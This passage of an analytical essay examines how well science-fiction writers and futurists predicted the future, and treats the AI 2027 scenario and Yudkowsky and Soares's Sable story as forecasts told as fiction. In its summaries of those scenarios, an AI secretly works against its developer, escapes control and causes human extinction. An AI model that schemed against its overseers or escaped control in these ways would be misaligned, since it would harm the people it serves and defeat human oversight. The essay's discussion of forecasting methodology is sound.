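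Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the difficult predictions than on the whole set, which is odd if the scale measures difficulty. The scorers had to guess what had seemed obvious decades earlier, even though they knew what had happened since. "Prescient" normally describes someone who turned out to be right, so a scorer might hesitate to use it for a prediction that failed. But Heinlein did worse on the difficult predictions, and the numbers are small. Someone who is right half the time will get at least five out of six predictions right about 11% of the time.

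### Storytellers who aren't telling stories

Arb took no predictions from fiction, so "Solution Unsatisfactory" didn't count toward Heinlein's score. The study measures how well the three men predicted when they didn't need a plot, so it can't show whether their fiction forecast well or badly.

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were free to make dull predictions, and sometimes did. Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, which would have made a poor adventure story. Karnofsky noticed that many of Clarke's correct predictions were essentially that progress wouldn't be too exciting. It would fit Bostrom's argument if dull predictions came true more often than exciting ones, but Karnofsky was giving an impression of one writer. Somebody could test this by having people rate how exciting each of Arb's predictions is, then comparing how often the dull and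 exciting ones came true.

A story's requirements can also affect nonfiction. At the end of 1983 Asimov wrote a newspaper article about life in 2019. He began with nuclear war, saying that if it came, too few people would be left to make describing the world worthwhile. He therefore assumed it wouldn't come, but warned that this was not necessarily a safe assumption. Nicholas Meyer thought film-makers put survivors in the future for a similar reason. The rest of Asimov's article covers only futures without nuclear war. He didn't say how likely he thought such a war was, so readers couldn't tell how far to discount his predictions.

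### Hit rates without probabilities

None of the three gave probabilities, so we can't tell whether they were well calibrated. If 45% of a forecaster's predictions came true, giving each one a 45% chance would have been well calibrated, while giving each one 95% would have been far too confident. The Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect to 2 for the worst possible, would be about 0.5 in the first case and about 1.0 in the second.

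*The Year 2000* is a famous book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A later study judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy interpreted Kahn and Wiener as 90–95% confident and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but he is more interested in whether they could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He did not ask Arb to estimate how confident Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein had been.

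A hit rate also doesn't penalise contradictions. Heinlein wrote that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and elsewhere that medicine would conquer the common cold, cancer and tooth decay. If he meant the same date, he was certain to get one hit and one miss on colds. If he had given probabilities for the two outcomes, they would have had to add up to 100%, and we would know which he thought more likely.

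### "Fine", or rounded up

Karnofsky thought Asimov looked quite impressive, Clarke seemed solid but hard to judge, and Heinlein was unserious and inaccurate. He called their overall record "fine", or about what we might naively expect from a reasonably thoughtful person trying something. He admits he has no numerical standard, since a 50% hit rate would be poor for predictions like Heinlein's that nobody will travel in time, but astonishing for predictions of the exact winners of the next ten World Cups.

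Karnofsky expects today's AI researchers to predict better than these novelists did, because they spend far more effort on their forecasts and state probabilities. He thinks that even a record like Asimov's would justify taking their forecasts seriously. The comparison is useful evidence against the claim that long-range prediction is hopeless. It is much weaker support for any particular forecast about AI, because a success rate for predictions about phones and satellites may not carry over to a change that would transform the whole economy.

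Luu judged futurists in general far more harshly. He graded people from Wikipedia's list of futurists, taking their words literally. Patrick Dixon scored 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%, while several others were too vague to score. Kurzweil had claimed to be 86% accurate. The more accurate predictors Luu found knew one field deeply and examined their own mistakes. One of them, the programmer Steve Yegge, scored about 50%. But Luu chose these predictors from memory and admits that this could bias the results.

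He has two main objections to the Big Three's scores. The first is that a near miss is still a miss. Arb put near misses and ambiguous cases in one category, so we can't separate them in the totals, but counting the whole category as wrong gives a lower limit:

| Author | Karnofsky's hit rate | If ambiguous cases and near misses all count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 47% | 40% |
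| Heinlein | 32% | 28% |

He also objects that Arb gave full marks to statements that could hardly be wrong. In one, the author asks whether computers would make sport too predictable to be interesting or leave enough uncertainty. In others, he says only that something "may well" happen or that an existing trend will become more important.

Some scores also depended on how Arb interpreted a phrase. In "Where To?", Heinlein wrote that a giant radar net run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb first marked this as right, apparently because of autopilots, but agreed to change it to ambiguous after a reader objected. Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!* notes that *Galaxy* printed "Where To?" in February 1952, straight after an article by L. Sprague de Camp on how earlier science fiction's predictions had failed.

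Luu's strictness also has a drawback. He refuses to grade predictions that something "may" happen, so a writer gets no credit for honest doubt. He agrees that the three novelists did significantly better than the futurists he graded, even with near misses counted as misses. He and Karnofsky disagree mostly about how strictly to grade and how much the record should reassure people who make long-range forecasts now.

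### Letting a program do the scoring

Jonny Spicer of Sage, which builds forecasting tools, tried to automate such studies. His *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025) describes having language models extract and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. Arb had found 14 predictions. OpenAI's o1 found 15, which together covered ten of Arb's, and it gave seven of those ten the same score. It missed two about fertility, perhaps because it did not classify them as technological, and two about space, which Spicer thinks it merged with others.

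Seven out of ten is encouraging, but Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's. The number of predictions o1 found also varied from 12 to 17 between runs. Agreement with Arb doesn't make a score correct, since Luu would have rejected some of Arb's scores. Newer models may well be more consistent, but they can't recover a date or a probability that Asimov never gave. Spicer was most unsure whether the method would work on implicit predictions, like those in fiction.

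### Scoring the stories themselves

Attempts to score fiction tend to be much rougher than Arb's work. Kondrashov, in *How many of Jules Verne's predictions came true?*, reports that 64 out of 108 did and credits the count only to "experts". This would make Verne's adventure novels more reliable than Asimov's essays, which is hard to believe. One of the hits is a flight to the Moon, but Verne's travellers are fired from an enormous gun, which would have killed them. The passage is therefore a hit or a miss depending on how much of it the scorer includes.

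It isn't always clear that a novel contains predictions. The New American, a conservative magazine, counts 137 predictions in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* while calling the book a satire. If Orwell meant it as a warning and people heeded it, a scorer would have to mark his predictions wrong even though the warning had worked.

H. G. Wells would be a good subject because he wrote both fiction and nonfiction about the future. The Wilson Quarterly reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, judged about 80% of the predictions in Wells's nonfiction book *Anticipations* (1901) at least partly right. Wells had published his novel *The War of the Worlds* three years earlier. A fair scorer could compare his fiction and nonfiction on the same subjects, such as transport and war.

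A proper study would start from a sample that wasn't selected for successful predictions, such as every story one magazine published over ten years. The researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as a prediction, since putting something in a story is only weak evidence that the author expected it. They would also need to set a deadline for each prediction and judge its difficulty using only what had been published before the story. Finally, they would need to score the details separately from the whole plot. Most of the details in "Solution Unsatisfactory" came true, but the plot as a whole did not, because nobody dropped radioactive dust on Berlin.

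Some methods for scoring old predictions already exist. For Open Philanthropy, Mullins analysed old long-term forecasts on subjects such as economics and agriculture. Earlier work on technology forecasts had found that those looking more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter-term ones, and that those based on quantitative information were more accurate than the rest. Most science fiction would be at a disadvantage on both counts.

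Such a study could also roughly estimate the selection ratio by comparing how often writers imagined each kind of event with how often it happened. But we can observe only one outcome for each date. Many writers imagined a nuclear war between the superpowers before 2000, and it did not happen. They may have greatly overrated the danger, or the world may have been lucky.

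## AI 2027, a forecast written as a story

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters who say their goal is predictive accuracy. Unlike most science fiction, it has deadlines and comes with numerical probabilities, so its predictions can be scored. It is also a test of whether publishing probabilities beside a story can stop the story from misleading people.

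In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain leads the field. Its AI agents are clumsy in 2025, but by early 2026 they make its algorithm research 50% faster. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. In March OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any of its engineers. By September a later model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human and is secretly working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the evidence to the *New York Times* in October, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to slow down with a Chinese rival two months behind.

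The reader then chooses an ending. If the committee keeps racing, OpenBrain has a superintelligence by December, robot factories spread over the next two years, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, which happens to work, and humans stay in control.

### How the team wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content of AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and took comments from more than 100 people. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending.

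The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits him with the fun parts and the team with the boring ones. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, while he was trying to guess what would happen. By his account, Alexander changed how the story reads but not the events, which remained the team's best guess. If so, the rewriting didn't change how likely the events were, though it may well have made them more convincing.

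The team wrote the race ending first, because it seemed the most plausible. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says they added the second partly because they wanted to know what success would look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They also tried to write a happy ending in which the world slows down for much longer than a few months, but gave up because they couldn't make the politics realistic. The happy ending they published depends on luck, and they do not recommend it as a plan.

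AI 2027 has two endings, which is better than one, but they are still only two paths, and they share every event up to October 2027. It has no version for a reader who doubts that China will steal the model or that one company will be far ahead.

### The probabilities beside the story

The distributions are in five supplements, on computing power, the date of the first superhuman programmer, the speed of progress after that, the goals AIs might have, and security. Boxes in the story summarise some of them, and one explains that the forecast mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026 and that later events are much less predictable. In the story, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything within 2027. AI 2027 calls this pace roughly a median guess, but says progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower.

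Lifland says the team tried to make the story as plausible as possible at that level of detail, though he knew many of the details were unlikely. They had to give Agent-4 a particular goal, for example, and he recalls giving the one they chose perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He also saw that always choosing the most likely next event leaves out surprises, as it did with the biased coin. A story written that way would never include an extraordinary event with a 3% chance each month, but the chance of it happening at least once in the 33 months to the end of 2027 is about 63%. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more such events, though critics would then have attacked each one as absurd.

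The authors doubted the story's most dramatic event, in which a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, kills all humans. Lifland puts the chance that such an AI would do this at less than 50%, and he says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. A misaligned AI would need very few of its resources to keep people alive.

The date in the title causes the most confusion. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their medians were somewhat later. AGI is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The mode and the median can be years apart. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over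 later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. She also sees a 74% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027.

The main dates in AI 2027 came from Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, rather than from the team's forecasts. For computing power, the team more or less made the forecasts first and based the story on them. By the time of publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped to 2028, but the team made few changes because, Lifland explains, moving the plot by a year would have taken a lot of work. He describes the forecasts of dates and speed mainly as an explanation of the team's reasoning.

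Revising a story takes longer than revising a probability, because moving one event means moving everything that depends on it. AI 2027 therefore kept its dates after its main author had changed his mind about them.

### Grading the first year

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the story's predictions for 2025. They estimated in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the story's pace. Some of the results were:

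| | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

To turn a pace into dates, we can divide the story's waiting times by it. The story begins its takeoff, the climb from automated programming to superintelligence, 21 months after publication and completes it after 33. At 65% of the pace, those become about 32 and 51 months:

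| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The authors got the same range at 65%, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved it to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

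The 65% figure depends heavily on how one averages. The authors averaged over categories and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, and the authors sensibly didn't want that subject to dominate. Still, in the simple calculation above, using 84% instead of 58% makes superintelligence arrive about a year and a half earlier.

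One of the measures was the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's model that matched the story's dates. It was growing at only 66% of the pace of the curve the team had published beside the story, but that curve contained an error.

Another low score came from a bad starting point. AI 2027 predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, and according to an exchange at Second Thoughts, progress on that measure ran at 17% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. To illustrate with invented figures, if the story has the speed-up rise steadily from 1.2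 to 1.5 over a year, and the real one rises from 1.05 to 1.25, the real increase is two-thirds of the predicted one. But the story reaches 1.25 after only two months, so the real year counts as two months of predicted progress, or 17%.

The writer at Second Thoughts objected that the overall 65% mostly reflects measures with little connection to what AI can do in the real world. Revenue arguably does have such a connection, and it was ahead of the story's forecast.

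*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, sounded more favourable. It found the world about one month behind the story, whose predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. But the story had been out for only five months at the end of August, so the world took six months to cover five months of predictions, a pace of about 83%.

The estimates rose during 2026. A note added in July put the pace at "more like 75%", and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave 70 to 90%. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed that forecasts should move in this direction, but he thought an AI able to automate all AI research would probably not arrive in 2027. He also worried that some people were now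 treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as only a possibility.

### What a pace leaves untested

Comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in AI 2027 is useful if the world is going through the story's events in order, but the comparison can't show whether it is. If progress reached the level the story describes for early 2027 and then stopped, AI 2027 could still have scored very well up to that point.

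The grading also covers the part of the story that was easiest to predict. *AI 2027* had said that its forecasts up to 2026 were better grounded than the later ones, and a commenter on *sorenj’s Shortform* remarked that we were still in the easy part. *About Us* describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. Agent-4, the whistleblower and the committee all come later. *AI 2027* compares guessing the strategy of an AI like Agent-4 to guessing the moves of a much better chess player.

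The 2025 results don't show which ending is likelier. Both endings follow from the same events, so a correct prediction about 2025 revenue is equally probable under either and doesn't change their relative odds. The results do bear on whether AI is advancing quickly, and someone who thought the story absurd because of its speed should take it more seriously now. But they could still reasonably think that AIs will turn out to be obedient, or that governments will step in much earlier.

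Some of the qualitative predictions were hard to get wrong. The authors say that a passage on how companies train models described what was already true in April 2025. They graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and in places they had to decide what they had meant. For example, they had predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling its user to die. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors list this as a possible counterexample, but a footnote in the story had excluded behaviour that users provoke, and users had partly provoked Grok. Claims about alignment are even harder to grade. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the grading pointed out that nobody can score a claim that a model was aligned until something goes badly wrong.

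The authors guessed in February that at the end of 2026 it would still be difficult to be highly confident either way about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

### Whether the story outran its models

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, as Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports. In June 2025, a blogger called titotal published a more detailed criticism, which examined the models behind the forecast's dates and argued that they had little support in theory or data. The blogger also objected to attaching weak models to a gripping story and presenting the result to a huge audience as rigorous research.

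One version of the timelines model shows what was at issue. It assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the total time for all the doublings is:

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + ... = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at a minute or a day. The forecast depends mostly on the choice of 10%, and there was little evidence for that number.

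Lifland accepts some of titotal's points about the models and says the team changed the models in response, but he rejects nearly all of the arguments against doing this kind of work. In July 2025 the team moved its median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman programmer a year and a half later. It still considered 2027 a serious possibility and did not change the story's plot.

The critics are right that the story persuades in ways the models can't. Lifland says one reason for writing a scenario was that it feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument. He also thinks Alexander's rewriting contributed a great deal to its success, and it got much more attention than he had expected. The forecasters in Istanbul showed that a convincing cause can make an outcome seem more likely, and *AI 2027* gives a cause for everything that happens in it. But nobody seems to have asked readers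 for their probabilities before and after reading it, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some readers may have started with estimates that were too low. Even if superintelligence arrives in 2027, that won't show that the 2025 models were sound, because a bad model can give the right date.

AI 2027 defends its story format on the grounds that writing down every step exposes gaps that vague predictions hide. For example, its authors failed to write a convincing long slowdown, and this taught them how much political cooperation one would need. They also had to choose a goal for Agent-4, so they listed the alternatives, and that list became a supplement.

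They also argue that concrete claims let others find mistakes. They offered $100 for each error, at least $250 to anyone who changed their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. This worked better for the numbers than for the plot. titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found real faults in the timelines model, while Lifland was disappointed by how few good rival scenarios people wrote. Numbers such as a growth rate are easier to correct than fictional events such as a committee meeting, but far fewer people would have looked at the numbers without the story.

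### What readers remembered

Astral Codex Ten's launch post in the spring of 2025, *Introducing AI 2027*, carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Press coverage did not always keep this caveat. When the authors published later dates at the turn of the year, the Croatian site tportal reported in the headline of *AI apokalipsa se odgađa* that Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027 and then moved the deadline. This combined the year in AI 2027's title with the story's most frightening scene. In the story, nobody dies in 2027. Humanity goes extinct in 2030, in one of the two endings, and the authors thought extinction at best about as likely as not even if a misaligned AI took over.

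The same article later mentions that 2027 was only the most likely year. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes the original claim as "plausible" and gives the authors' revised range of 2029 to 2032, but also calls 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment". The columnist Twyman, in *The Approach of the 2030s*, remembers a moment of decision around October 2027, when the story's plot branches, and finds the later dates confusing.

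JD Vance, the American vice-president, appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview when he discussed the arms race with China, which also features in its plot.

To correct the record, the AI Futures Project followed the note of November 2025 with a post in January 2026 subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". The date had drawn more attention than the team expected, and Lifland thinks the name *AI 2027* is partly to blame. Even people who looked at the distributions could misread them. The front page of the team's model at first showed results based on Lifland's settings, and journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo, although the graphs were labeled as Lifland's.

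These examples come mostly from the press, which prefers predictions of doom with a specific date, and the Croatian and Romanian articles both rely on the same report in the *Guardian*. Readers who remembered a range of dates would have had less reason to write about the forecast. Still, the authors had to keep explaining a distribution they had published on the first day, and nobody needed reminding of the plot, which suggests that the story was easier to remember.

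### A scenario without numbers, and a debate between robots

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses a story differently. The middle part of the book follows Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its makers' control and eventually causes human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events will happen this way. They argue that the ending is easy to predict even though the path is very hard to predict, much as a chess novice can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing how.

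This avoids confusing a path with a forecast. The claim is about the total probability of all the paths that lead to extinction, and Sable's is one of them. But a single path can't show that other paths also lead to extinction. The arguments in the rest of the book have to do that, and if a reader finds them weak, Sable's story is not a reason to accept the claim anyway.

Yudkowsky has also faced the charge he made famous. In his dialogue on "fleshling safety", two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about whether the fleshy creatures on a distant planet could become dangerous. Trapaucius is confident they couldn't. Klurl suggests things such creatures might do, and when the robots arrive, the planet turns out to be present-day Earth, where his examples are true.

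A LessWrong reader accused Yudkowsky of generalizing from fictional evidence. Yudkowsky had said the piece was best read as nonfiction in a fictional frame, so its events illustrate its arguments. The character Klurl looks wise because his guesses come true, but they come true because Yudkowsky chose the planet. The reader compared this to a story in which someone prays and then wins the lottery. People do pray and do win lotteries, but the story would still be misleading about prayer.

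Another reader replied that Klurl's examples are the opposite of fictional evidence, because humans exist and do these things. Klurl also denies several times that he can predict exactly what they will find, and he gives his opponent's arguments some weight. The reader added that every story has to turn out one way, and that the outcome is fair if it represents what usually happens. A story about someone who takes a woodworking class and then builds a table is fair, although some students never learn. The lottery story is unfair because most people who pray don't win.

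The critic agreed that fairness depends on the real probabilities, but thought that Klurl's run of correct guesses would make readers overestimate how much such arguments can predict. Yudkowsky could have shown several planets where the guesses narrowly missed. The defender admitted that some readers might draw the wrong conclusion, but thought using an example they already knew was worth the risk.

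The accusation seems partly right. Earth is a single example, which is enough to refute a claim that creatures like us can't exist. But it is much weaker evidence of how often a planet would turn out like ours, and the dialogue's only evidence on that question is the planet Yudkowsky picked. The two readers could agree on the rule and still disagree about the story, because they had different probabilities in mind before reading it.
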